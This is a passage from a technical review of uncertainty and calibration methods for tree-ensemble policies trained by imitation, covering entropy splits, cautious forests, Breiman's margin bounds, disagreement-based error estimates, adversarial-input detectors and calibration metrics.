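Gaps inside the data can be equally hard to detect. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a curve that has training data between 0 and 3 and between 7 and 10. The model's uncertainty band widens in the gap between them. The paper names random forests as a typical way to capture this uncertainty. But suppose a teacher always turned left in the lower range and right in the upper range, with training examples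 0.1 apart. If the algorithm places thresholds halfway between neighbouring examples, a tree that saw all the data splits at 5, and a tree whose sample lacks the example at 3 splits at 4.95. Nearly all thresholds fall between 4.8 and 5.2, so the trees disagree only in a narrow strip in the middle of the gap. At 4, the trees all predict a left turn, even though the nearest example is ten times the usual spacing away.

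In *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, Kanazawa (2025) takes the opposite view to Wager and colleagues. He considers forests and boosted trees poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty because trees inherently extrapolate poorly, and he recommends his own forest method mainly for aleatoric uncertainty. The example of the gap supports him on missing data. Disagreement between trees shows where another random sample of the same data could have changed the answer, so it detects a lack of data only where that lack makes the answer sensitive to the sample.

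### Using the number of examples in each leaf

Label proportions leave out how many examples a leaf holds, which helps in detecting missing data. With two actions and the Laplace correction, a leaf whose examples all have the same label gives that label a probability of 0.67 if it holds one example and 0.99 if it holds a hundred. If all ten trees reach one-example leaves with the same label, the total entropy is 0.92 bits. If those leaves hold a hundred examples each, it is 0.08 bits.

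Shaker and Hüllermeier apply this smoothing before they split the entropy, so sparse leaves raise their total. But the split then counts the added uncertainty as aleatoric, although it comes from a shortage of examples. If ten trees all return 0.67, their mutual information (the epistemic part) is zero, and all 0.92 bits count as aleatoric. In the three-tree example, smoothing lowers the epistemic part from 0.26 to 0.15 bits because it pulls the trees' predictions closer together.

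Their second measure avoids this error by working with the counts directly. It asks how strongly the examples in a leaf support each of two actions. Let θ be the unknown probability of the first action in the leaf box, and let the leaf hold k examples of the first action and m of the second. The relative likelihood of a value of θ is

π(θ) = θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵐ / (the maximum of this expression over all θ).

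It is 1 for the value that fits the counts best and close to 0 for values that the counts make implausible. The support for each action is then

support for the first = max over θ of min(π(θ), 2θ − 1),

support for the second = max over θ of min(π(θ), 1 − 2θ).

An action has strong support if some plausible value of θ clearly favours it. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, so it is high when the data are consistent with a clear preference for either action. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support, so it is high when no plausible value of θ clearly favours either action.

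For a leaf with a single example of the first action, π(θ) = θ. The support for the first action is 1, reached at θ = 1. The support for the second is 1/3, because θ and 1 − 2θ are equal at θ = 1/3. The leaf's epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.33 and its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The same calculation for other leaves gives:

| Examples of each action | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
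| 1 and 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As their definitions require, epistemic uncertainty now falls and aleatoric uncertainty rises as evenly mixed examples accumulate in a leaf. But Shaker and Hüllermeier calculate the likelihood measure separately for each tree's leaf and then average the results over the trees. If five trees reach leaves with a hundred examples of one action and five reach leaves with a hundred examples of the other, both averages are practically zero. They therefore don't reflect the disagreement between trees, which the entropy split was designed to measure.

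Shaker and Hüllermeier compared the two methods using forests of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. They trained each forest on 70% of the data, ranked its predictions on the other 30% by uncertainty, and measured how accuracy on the remaining predictions changed as they discarded the most uncertain ones. They report results for two data sets, averaged over 100 random splits, and mention very similar results for others. Accuracy rose as they discarded more predictions, for both methods and for rankings by either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. They found no systematic difference between the methods, and neural networks did about as well as forests.

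These results support using either measure to find likely errors. They provide little evidence that the measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since both helped find errors and the data contain no true uncertainty values to compare them with. The test examples also came from the same source as the training examples, so the experiment could not test how the measures behave in states far from the training data.

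### Forests that can return more than one action

A cautious random forest uses leaf counts to decide whether to name a single answer at all. Zhang, Quost and Masson (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests*, describe the method for two classes, which here are two actions. If a leaf holds N examples, n of which have the first action, its probability for that action is an interval:

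from n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s).

The parameter s acts as s extra examples with unknown labels. The lower end of the interval is calculated as if they all belonged to the other action, and the upper end as if they all belonged to this one. With s = 2, a leaf with one example of the first action gives an interval from 0.33 to 1, and a leaf with a hundred gives 0.98 to 1.

The forest's belief in the first action is then the share of trees whose whole interval lies at or above 0.5. The action's plausibility is the share whose interval extends above 0.5. If the belief exceeds one half, the forest returns the first action. If the plausibility is below one half, it returns the second. Otherwise it returns both, and a person or another program has to choose.

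If all ten trees give each action 50%, every interval extends above and below 0.5, so the belief is 0, the plausibility is 1 and the forest returns both actions. The forest also returns both if five trees strongly support one action, five strongly support the other, and their leaves hold many examples, but belief and plausibility are then both exactly 0.5. If each of the ten trees has only one example, and it supports the first action, every interval begins at 0.33 when s = 2, so the forest again returns both actions. This third result improves on the entropy split, which found no epistemic uncertainty in that case.

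The improvement depends on s, however. With s = 1, the interval for a leaf with one example begins at exactly 0.5, which is enough to count towards the belief, so the forest returns the first action with no indication of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of s remains an open problem and that the usual recommendation is 1 or 2. These values lead to opposite decisions in this example.

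The method is also less cautious about disagreement between trees than readers might expect from its name. In the three-tree example with s = 2, the intervals for the second action run from 0.11 to 0.33, from 0.53 to 0.67 and from 0.63 to 0.88. Two of the three lie wholly above one half, so the forest returns the second action, even though the total entropy is almost at its maximum. With ten trees whose leaves each hold many training examples, a six-to-four vote is enough for the forest to return an action.

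When the forest returns both actions, the output alone does not show whether the evidence conflicts or is scarce. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest realistic changes to the input that would produce a single answer. In a control task, this search might show that the forest would return only one action if the load on one line were slightly lower. That identifies the variable the decision depends on, but not which action is right.

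None of the count-based methods solves the problem of states far from the data. The outermost leaf may hold a hundred examples, all near the edge of the data. A state far beyond that edge falls into the same leaf, so it gets the same count, the same narrow interval and the same smoothed probability of 0.99.

### Why comparing whole forests hides disagreement

If a developer measures epistemic uncertainty by training several forests on the same data and comparing their outputs, the measured uncertainty shrinks as trees are added to each forest, even if the evidence has not changed.

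Kirsch explains this effect for ensembles of ensembles in general. Each member of the larger ensemble is itself an average over many models. As the number of models in each average increases, all the averages approach the same limit, and the disagreement between them vanishes. The chain rule for mutual information shows where it goes:

disagreement among all models = disagreement between ensembles + disagreement within ensembles.

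As the ensembles grow, the disagreement between them shrinks, but the total on the left need not. Nearly all the disagreement ends up within the individual ensembles, where comparing their averages cannot detect it.

The argument applies directly to random forests, whose trees are independent draws once the training data are fixed. Suppose every tree assigns all its probability to one of two actions, and is equally likely to favor either. The disagreement among all the trees is then 1 bit, but the disagreement between many forests is only about 0.08 bits if each has ten trees and 0.007 bits if each has a hundred. This remaining disagreement is sampling noise in the vote share, which reflects the number of trees and gives little information about the amount of data.

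Kirsch's experiments used neural networks. In one, he divided 24 image classifiers into groups and measured how much the groups' averages disagreed on photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had not been trained to recognise. As the groups got larger, their averages disagreed less, and the disagreement gradually became worse at distinguishing unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones.

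A random forest's individual trees remain available, so the simple remedy is to compute the mutual information across trees instead of across forests. This keeps the full disagreement among the trees, and adding trees makes the estimate more stable instead of pushing it to zero. A log that records only the forest's averaged probabilities lacks the information needed for this calculation.

### Uncertainty for boosted trees

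The entropy split needs several models that each predict the whole answer. Each tree in a boosted ensemble only corrects the trees before it, so Malinin and colleagues treat a whole boosted ensemble as one model. They train ten ensembles of 1,000 trees each, with different random seeds, and apply the split across them.

The paper compares two sources of randomness. The first is fitting each tree to a random subset of the training examples. The second, stochastic gradient Langevin boosting, adds random noise to the corrections that each tree learns and slightly shrinks the total from earlier trees before adding the new one. With suitable settings and enough rounds, the ensembles produced by Langevin boosting come close to being random draws from the Bayesian distribution over models. Random subsets do not offer this guarantee. In practice the two methods performed almost equally well.

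Training ten ensembles takes ten times as much computation as training one, so Malinin and colleagues also construct a virtual ensemble from a single boosted model. Its ten members are shorter versions of that model, cut off at every fiftieth tree in the second half of training. Adding up the full model's trees produces the outputs of these shorter versions along the way, so they require almost no further computation. However, they share most of their trees and therefore make similar predictions.

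Malinin and colleagues first used two categorical inputs with nine values each. They supplied 1,000 training examples for every combination of values except those in a heart-shaped region, which had none. The epistemic uncertainty of ten separately trained models marked out this region perfectly. The spirals were harder because their inputs are continuous. Thresholds near the border between classes varied from model to model, so the models disagreed there despite ample data, which slightly raised the epistemic uncertainty along the borders.

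For realistic data sets, the test was to tell ordinary examples from foreign ones taken from an unrelated data set, such as one describing songs. The score is the probability that a foreign example receives a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one, so a random guess would achieve 50%. The results for Langevin boosting include:

| Data set | Total uncertainty, ten models | Epistemic part, ten models | Epistemic part, virtual ensemble |
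|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (classification) | 51% | 89% | 85% |
| KDD-Churn (classification) | 75% | 98% | 92% |
| Concrete (regression) | 81% | 92% | 56% |
| Energy (regression) | 89% | 100% | 32% |
| Kin8nm (regression) | 43% | 45% | 45% |

Separating epistemic uncertainty helped greatly on some data sets but hardly at all on Kin8nm, where the result was worse than guessing. The virtual ensemble did well in classification but often failed in regression. Malinin and colleagues attribute this difference to the categorical variables in their classification data, which appear to make the ensemble's members more diverse. The states of many control tasks consist mainly of continuous measurements, so the regression results may be the better guide for those tasks.

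Total uncertainty was better at finding ordinary errors than epistemic uncertainty alone. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of errors and 100 a perfect one, total uncertainty scored 72 on the Adult data and epistemic uncertainty scored 49. This makes sense because errors also occur where data are plentiful but noisy. Recognising unfamiliar states therefore requires a different measure from recognising close decisions. Training ten models instead of one brought little advantage in finding ordinary errors.

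A later method takes its uncertainty from inside the leaves of a single model. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* stores three numbers in each leaf: the output, the number of examples c and the variance s² of the outputs that the individual examples suggest. The variance of an average of c independent values is s²/c, and the method adds these terms over all the trees:

variance of the prediction = s₁²/c₁ + … + s_N²/c_N.

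If three leaves each have s² = 4 and 100 examples, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.35. With four examples in each leaf, it is 1.73. The method works for forests and boosted trees. One version draws a reward for each action from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance, then takes the action with the highest draw, so it sometimes tries an action whose reward is uncertain.

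The formula assumes that the trees' outputs are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, and it is especially doubtful for boosted trees. A leaf with two identical examples has zero variance, so the method can report no uncertainty when there is very little evidence. In a bandit problem, underestimating uncertainty mostly leads to some missed exploration, but a policy that relies on the estimate to recognise unfamiliar states may act when it should not.

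### Recognising unusual combinations of leaves

The measures above use the contents of the leaves. Devos and colleagues instead compare the output configuration, the list of leaves that an input reaches, with the configurations of the training data. An input may reach a familiar leaf in every tree even though no training example reached the same combination of leaves.

Their OC-score counts how many leaves differ from the most similar known configuration:

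OC-score(s) = the smallest number of trees in which s and a reference example reach different leaves.

The reference examples are training examples that the ensemble classified correctly and gave the same label as the new input. For an imitation-trained policy, they would be recorded states in which the ensemble and the teacher both take the action that the ensemble takes in s. If an ensemble has 20 trees and the most similar reference state shares 14 leaves with s, the score is 20 − 14 = 6. A high score means that no reference state reaches a combination of leaves similar to that of s. The method doesn't use the values in the leaves, so it applies to boosted trees as well as forests.

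Devos and colleagues tested the score on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model err. They used eight data sets and three kinds of tree ensemble, and compared the score with the ensemble's own confidence and three other detectors. Confidence worked well as a detector when the changes were the smallest that produced an error, because these inputs only just crossed the border between two labels. It often worked less well when the changes were larger. On a data set of speech sounds, the average probability of the predicted label was 0.99 for normal examples and 0.66 for the smallest adversarial changes. For changes about five times as large, it was 0.996, so the ensemble was more confident in these errors than in its ordinary predictions.

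The OC-score performed best overall and remained stable as the size of the changes increased. It was also fast, taking between 0.002 and 0.97 milliseconds per example, and it lost little accuracy when the reference set held only a small fraction of the training data. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult in practice to set the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious.

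*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, a later version of this work by Devos, Perini and colleagues, adds a theorem that adversarial examples have a higher expected OC-score than normal examples if no two splits in the ensemble are identical and the adversarial examples reach unusual configurations. The second condition is close to the conclusion, so the support for the method still comes mainly from the experiments.

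The OC-score does not detect how far a state is from the training data either. The robot at 5 metres per second reaches the same leaves as at the top recorded speed, so its score is zero if the reference set contains a matching state. An extreme state gets a high score only if it combines leaves that did not occur together in training, for instance a very high speed with a nearly empty battery. Comparing each variable with its range in the training data would catch the excessive speed. General anomaly detectors, which examine the inputs instead of the leaves, can also complement the OC-score. They performed poorly in most of Devos and colleagues' tests but did better on three data sets where the largest changes moved examples very far from the training data.

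In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Iceman, a system that does most of its computation before deployment. For each correctly classified example in the training and validation data, a verification program finds all the regions within a fixed distance where the ensemble's label changes. In operation, Iceman flags any input inside or close to one of these regions. They report detection performance of at least 98% in four case studies, at 5 to 115 times the speed of the previous best method. Because the regions surround known examples, the method suits attacks that alter an input only slightly. Even without an attacker, a series of its own actions can take a policy to unfamiliar states, which may lie far from every region the program examined.

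## When trees that agree are also right

Even in familiar states, where every leaf holds plenty of examples, agreement between trees is a reason to trust the policy only if trees that agree tend to be right. Most theory on this question concerns classifiers, where each input has one correct label. For a policy trained by imitation, the label is the teacher's action, so the theory applies to whether the policy matches the teacher. It applies to whether the policy chooses well only where the teacher's action is good.

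### Independent and identical voters

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is an early argument for trusting a majority. It assumes that jurors decide independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *When are ensembles really effective?*). Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows.

Suppose 21 trees choose between two actions and each tree is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

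Σ C(21, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 11, …, 21, which is about 0.83.

If the 21 trees are identical, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like a single tree.

The same vote count is also much weaker evidence when the trees are identical. In an example with 21 trees, each tree is right 60% of the time, and the two possible actions are equally likely to be right beforehand. If the trees are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its action by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The winning action then has a 60% chance of being right after a vote of 11 to 10, and a 94% chance after a vote of 14 to 7. A unanimous vote puts the odds at about 5,000 to 1. If the trees are identical, every vote is unanimous, but the odds that they are right are only 1.5 to 1.

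*Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) cites a proof by Hansen and Salamon that an ensemble's error falls to zero as the number of independent voters grows, if the average voter errs less than half the time. It adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. The trees in a random forest make correlated errors, so they fall somewhere between independent voters and identical ones.

### Breiman's margin and bound

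Breiman derived a limit on a forest's error that takes this dependence into account. For each example, he defines the margin as

m = (vote share of the true label) − (largest vote share of any other label).

The quantity m uses the true label, unlike the margin described earlier. The forest is wrong when m is negative. The average of m over all examples is the forest's strength, s (a number here, not a state).

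The derivation has three steps:

1. If s is positive, m can only be negative by falling at least s below its own average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any quantity strays that far, so the error is at most var(m)/s².
2. The margin is an average over trees. A single tree contributes +1 if it votes for the true label, −1 if it votes for the strongest rival and 0 otherwise. The variance of such an average is at most ρ times the mean variance of a single tree's contribution, where ρ is the mean correlation between two trees' contributions.
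3. A contribution never exceeds 1 in size, so its variance is on average at most 1 − s².

Together these give

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s².

With s = 0.6, the bound on the forest's error rate is 0.36 for ρ = 0.2 and 1.07 for ρ = 0.6. The second bound is uninformative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. With two actions, a strength of 0.6 means that the average tree is right 80% of the time, but even the bound for ρ = 0.2 guarantees only that the forest is right at least 64% of the time.

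Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and one of his experiments shows how loose it can be. He simulated data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying little information. A forest that considered ten randomly chosen inputs at each split had a strength of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.045, so the bound on its error is 88%. Its actual error on 4,000 test examples was 3.0%.

The average tree in that forest was wrong 65% of the time, so the true class received about 35% of the votes on average. The most popular wrong class received about 13%. The forest was still right in 97% of cases because the wrong votes were spread over nine classes. A rule that rejected every decision with a vote share below one half would have discarded many correct ones.

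Trees can also agree more while their decisions get worse. On sonar data with 60 inputs and two classes, Breiman varied the number of inputs considered at each split from 1 to 50. Beyond about four, the strength stayed constant while the correlation kept rising, and the error gradually increased. With two classes, a higher correlation at the same strength means that any two trees agree more often, so the forest would have looked more reliable from its vote shares as its error rose.

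### The lead hides the sign of the margin

A policy in operation has the votes but not the true label. It can compute the winner's lead over the runner-up, but not Breiman's margin. With two actions,

lead = |m|,

so a lead of 0.5 fits a margin of +0.5, where the forest is right, and a margin of −0.5, where it is wrong. With more actions, the lead equals the margin if the forest is right. If the forest is wrong, the margin is at least as far below zero as the lead is above it, because the true label may not even be the runner-up.

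*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 75% of the classifiers always output label 1 and the other 25% always output label 2, so the votes are the same whichever labels are correct. The majority is always right if label 1 is correct for all the data, right half the time if each label is correct for half the data, and always wrong if label 2 is correct for all the data. The strength in these cases is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 respectively, so Breiman's derivation, which needs a positive strength, applies only to the first.

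Finding out which case applies requires labels. Breiman estimates strength and correlation from the training data, using for each example only the trees that were not trained on it. This makes a separate test set unnecessary, but the results are averages over states like those in the data. A forest with an average error of 5% may still have a region, containing up to 5% of the states, where its trees all agree and are wrong.

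### Bounds from pairs of trees

Later bounds replace Breiman's correlation with a quantity that is easier to estimate, namely how often two randomly drawn trees are wrong together. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*. Let W be the share of trees that are wrong on an example. A majority vote can fail only if W is at least one half, and then 4W² is at least 1. The forest's error is therefore at most four times the average of W². Since W² is the probability that two randomly drawn trees are both wrong,

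forest error ≤ 4 × joint error.

With two actions, two trees disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The joint error then equals the mean error of a tree minus half the disagreement rate, which gives

forest error ≤ 4 × mean tree error − 2 × disagreement.

A simpler bound, twice the mean tree error, ignores how the errors overlap. The pairwise bound is tighter when trees disagree more often than they err. For the 21 independent trees above, the simple bound is 0.80, the pairwise bound is 0.69 and the true error is 0.17. For the identical trees, the pairwise bound is 1.6, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

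An older result, the C-bound, uses the same two quantities and is at least as tight when both are known exactly. It gives 0.53 for the independent trees. But it divides by an expression that can be close to zero, so small errors in the estimates can change the bound a lot.

The minus sign in front of the disagreement comes from comparing different forests whose trees are equally accurate. Trees that disagree more make fewer errors together, so voting corrects more of their individual errors. Between states within one forest, more disagreement can instead mean more doubt, as with the independent trees, where a larger lead meant better odds.

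Masegosa and colleagues measured these quantities for forests of 100 fully grown trees. In four of their two-class data sets, the results were as follows, with the third column calculated from their figures:

| Data set | Mean tree error | Two trees disagree | Two trees that agree are wrong | Forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.9% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Cod-RNA | 8.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
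| Phishing | 5.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Splice | 17.6% | 25.2% | 6.6% | 3.0% |

The trees for Splice disagreed more than those for Adult, yet the Splice forest made less than a fifth as many errors. Someone who judged the two forests by average agreement would have trusted the less accurate one.

The bounds were still weak guarantees. After allowing for the limited data, the pairwise bound was the tightest of those compared on 5 of 17 data sets, and the simple bound was tightest on most of the others. For Splice, the pairwise bound was 44%, while the actual error was 3%. The pairwise bound was more useful for deciding how much each tree's vote should count. Minimising it left the error on Splice at 3%, whereas minimising the simple bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and raised the error to 11%.

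Theisen and colleagues make the bounds tighter by adding a condition they call competence. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

"When are Ensembles Really Effective?" proves that a majority vote of a competent ensemble errs no more often than its members do on average. It also shows that the gain from voting depends on the ratio of the members' disagreement to their mean error. With two classes, the fraction of errors that voting removes is at most this ratio and at least the ratio minus one. The forests in the table fit this result. Voting removed 19% of the errors on Adult, where the ratio is 0.84, and 83% on Splice, where it is 1.43.

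Theisen and colleagues tested competence on held-out labelled data for several kinds of ensemble, including random forests of 100 trees, and found that it held broadly. In six of eight settings, the gain from voting rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96. For forests, the gain and the ratio increased as the trees were allowed more leaves, until the trees fitted their training samples perfectly. Both then stayed constant because a tree with pure leaves has nothing left to split.

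Competence is still a weak basis for trusting an individual decision. With two actions, a forest is competent if, for any cutoff, it is right in at least half of the decisions where the winner's lead is no larger than that cutoff. Accuracy does not have to rise with the lead. For example, a forest might get 54 of 60 decisions with small leads right, but only 16 of 40 unanimous decisions. This forest is competent, although its unanimous decisions are much less accurate than its close ones.

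Kim and colleagues refine the bound further by measuring polarization, the ratio of the ensemble's error to the joint error. This ratio can be as high as 4 in general but is at most 2 for competent ensembles. They conjecture that it is below 4/3 for neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and their image-recognition experiments largely support this. They did not test forests. In Masegosa and colleagues' two-class data, the ratio ranges from 0.59 for Splice to 1.40 for Adult, excluding one data set on which the forest made no errors. So no single factor converts disagreement among a forest's trees into the forest's error.

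### Predicting error from disagreement

Under one further condition, disagreement alone is enough to estimate how often a model errs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate random parts of the same training data. The two classifiers agreed on new examples about as often as either one was correct. They found this for neural networks on images and for single decision trees on 92 small classification tasks.

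*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) explains this match by calibration, the agreement between confidence and observed frequency. If the vote shares of an ensemble of separately trained models are calibrated, two members disagree, on average, as often as a single member is wrong. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves the result under a weaker form of calibration, which needs to hold only for all classes combined.

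For example, suppose a forest chooses between two actions, its trees split 80 to 20 in every state, and the majority is right in 80% of states, as calibration requires. A randomly drawn tree is wrong when it votes with a wrong majority (probability 0.8 × 0.2) or against a right one (0.2 × 0.8), which is 32% of the time. Two randomly drawn trees also disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the majority is instead right in 95% of states, a randomly drawn tree is wrong only 23% of the time, but two trees still disagree 32% of the time.

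The estimate is for a single tree, not the forest, which has an error of 20% in the calibrated example. It's also an average over states, so it doesn't identify which decisions are wrong. A developer can't estimate the forest's error by comparing two large forests grown from the same data, either. As Kirsch showed for ensembles in general, averaging removes most of the disagreement between them, so the rule would predict almost no error however often both forests were wrong.

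The forests that Masegosa and colleagues trained show how well the rule works for trees that learn from overlapping samples. On the SvmGuide1 data set, disagreement and mean tree error were both 4.6%. On Adult, disagreement would have underestimated the error. It overestimated the error on 14 of the 17 data sets, by more than 40% on Splice. A developer without labels cannot know which case applies, because checking calibration also requires labels.

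### Mistakes that every tree shares

Voting can correct an error, and disagreement can reveal it, only if some of the trees avoid it. How often trees are wrong together varies between problems. When one tree in the Adult forest was wrong, a second tree was also wrong about 58% of the time, compared with 28% in the Splice forest.

For forests that estimate action values, an exact formula separates the visible part of the error from the hidden part. *Popular Ensemble Methods* attributes it to Krogh and Vedelsby. For an average of M predictions,

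squared error of the average = mean squared error of the trees − variance between the trees.

The three trees in the earlier example predict 9, 10 and 11, so their variance is 0.67. If the true value is 10, the trees' mean squared error is also 0.67, and the forest is exactly right. If the true value is 4, the trees' mean squared error is 36.67 and the forest's is 36. The variance is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the error that all three trees share.

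In imitation, trees can share an error because their teacher made it. Whether they copy the teacher's mistakes depends on how those mistakes are distributed. Breiman changed 5% of the training labels at random in nine small data sets. The error of his basic forest changed little, with relative changes between a 6.6% fall and a 7.9% rise, because the wrong labels were scattered among a larger number of correct ones. AdaBoost was much less robust, with increases of up to 49%, because it gives increasing weight to examples it gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. A forest can therefore limit the effect of a teacher's occasional mistakes.

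Now suppose the same 5% of wrong labels all come from one situation. Whenever a wall is close on the left, the teacher steers into it. Every tree trains on the same wrong label for these examples, with no correct examples nearby to outvote them. The vote share is 1, the entropy is 0, and the leaves may hold hundreds of examples. Breiman's margin is +1 when measured against the teacher's action, but −1 when measured against the action that avoids the wall. Testing on more states labelled by the same teacher does not reveal the mistakes, because they match the teacher's labels.

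Brown and Petrik trained boosted trees to imitate a neural network on the cart-pole task, and the trees did better than the network. The network sometimes let the pole fall, but the trees kept it up for the full 200 steps in every run. Brown and Petrik suggest that the network had overfitted and that the trees were resistant enough not to copy this. The result is consistent with the network's mistakes being irregular, but they did not examine the mistakes, and cart-pole has a simple solution. The forest that Jain and colleagues trained on a robot controller also avoided the controller's crash, but only by coincidence.

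If the state omits a variable, every tree can be wrong even when all the labels are correct. Brown and Petrik describe a case at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The decision trees recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes complications much more likely. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed complications, and the models learned from those outcomes without accounting for the treatment. Data from more patients treated under the same policy would have strengthened the pattern in every tree. The researchers found the problem by reading the trees' rules. A gap in the data that makes outcome estimates dangerous can be harmless when a model is trained to imitate decisions.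 Here, a model trained to imitate the hospital's decisions would have learned to admit patients with asthma.

Trees can agree on a wrong action when the teacher uses information that its imitator lacks. Suppose a robot's teacher can detect whether a door is open and turns left if it is and right if it is not, but the recorded state omits the door. If the door was open in 90% of the recorded runs, about 90% of the actions in large leaves will be left turns. Nearly every tree then votes for left, even when the door is closed. The vote share is close to 1, which hides the conflict in the data, while the averaged leaf probability of about 0.9 still partly reflects it. If the door was open in every recorded run, the leaves contain only left turns, so every confidence measure computed from them is at its maximum when the robot first meets a closed door.

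## Turning scores into reliable error rates

A developer can convert vote shares into error rates by comparing the ensemble's actions with the teacher's in states that the ensemble did not train on. For a vote share of 0.9, the developer counts how often the two agree in states where the ensemble has that vote share. If they agree 97% of the time, the vote share was too low, and the developer can report 0.97 instead. The resulting error rate measures only disagreement with the teacher, whose action may be wrong.

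### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(the chosen action matches the label, given confidence c) = c.

Calibration is a condition on the average over all states with the same confidence. Suppose a forest has a confidence of 0.8 in two equally common kinds of state, and matches the teacher every time in one kind but only 60% of the time in the other. It is still calibrated, because it matches the teacher 80% of the time on average. In an extreme example from *Random Forest Calibration*, a forecaster gives every home team a 60% chance of winning, whoever is playing, and is calibrated if home teams win 60% of their matches.

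In the following example, an ensemble reports only three levels of confidence over 100 held-out states:

| Confidence | States | Matches with the teacher | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie above it, so the ensemble is underconfident. Real scores take many values, so developers group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, before plotting.

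The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of states, which here is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It is 0.119 here, and replacing the ensemble's confidences with the observed frequencies would lower it to 0.109.

A confidence measure can have a low ECE without being useful. The ensemble matches the teacher in 86 of the 100 states, so reporting 0.86 in every state would give an ECE of zero but would not distinguish one state from another. The Brier score would rise to 0.120 because of this loss. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers and found the same effect. The classifier that always predicted the overall class frequencies ranked best on a measure closely related to ECE. ECE also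 depends on the number of bins, and *Random Forest Calibration* cites an experiment by Gruber and Buettner in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher ECE than a mediocre one.

The log-loss penalizes confident mistakes most severely. It is infinite if the model assigns a probability of zero to something that happens even once.

### How forests and boosted trees depart from calibration

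Forests tend not to predict probabilities near 0 or 1. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems and found this distortion in forests on five of them. They attribute it to variance among the trees, because when the correct probability is near 0 or 1, the trees' errors mostly move the average towards the middle. Suppose the correct probability is 1, nine trees return 1, and a tenth returns 0.5 because its sample lacked the relevant examples. The average is 0.95, and the other trees cannot offset the error because none can return more than 1.

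The small, pure leaves of deep trees have the opposite effect. *Random Forest Calibration* splits the expected Brier score into three parts. The first is the randomness of the labels, which no model can remove. The second, grouping loss, comes from giving the same probability to states whose true probabilities differ, and larger trees usually reduce it. The third, calibration loss, comes from misjudging the frequency within a group, and it usually grows as leaves get smaller. In the paper's example, which counts the error for both classes, the expected score is 0.50 with one leaf and 0.38 with two, but it rises to about 0.75 when the tree is split until every leaf is pure. On simulated data, forests with a maximum depth of 4 were better calibrated than those with a depth of 2 or 8.

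For boosted trees, the direction of the error depends on the loss function. Almost all the scores from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's AdaBoost trees lay in the middle of the scale, because AdaBoost reduces the margin on easy examples to increase it on examples near the border between classes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, also boosted full decision trees on the log-loss. These ensembles became overconfident, as expected when trees can separate the training data perfectly. The average log-loss on test data was 0.48 for AdaBoost and 0.50 for boosting on the log-loss.

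That result does not hold for every modern library. CatBoost's uncalibrated probabilities had the second-best average rank for log-loss among Manokhin and Grønhaug's 21 classifiers. A developer therefore has to measure the direction and size of the error for each ensemble.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

The usual remedy is to keep the ensemble unchanged and fit a second, much simpler model that maps its score to a probability. With two actions, the score can be the probability of one of them. With more actions, the simplest approach is to predict only whether the chosen action matches the label.

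**Platt scaling** assumes that the map is an S-shaped curve:

P(match | score f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)).

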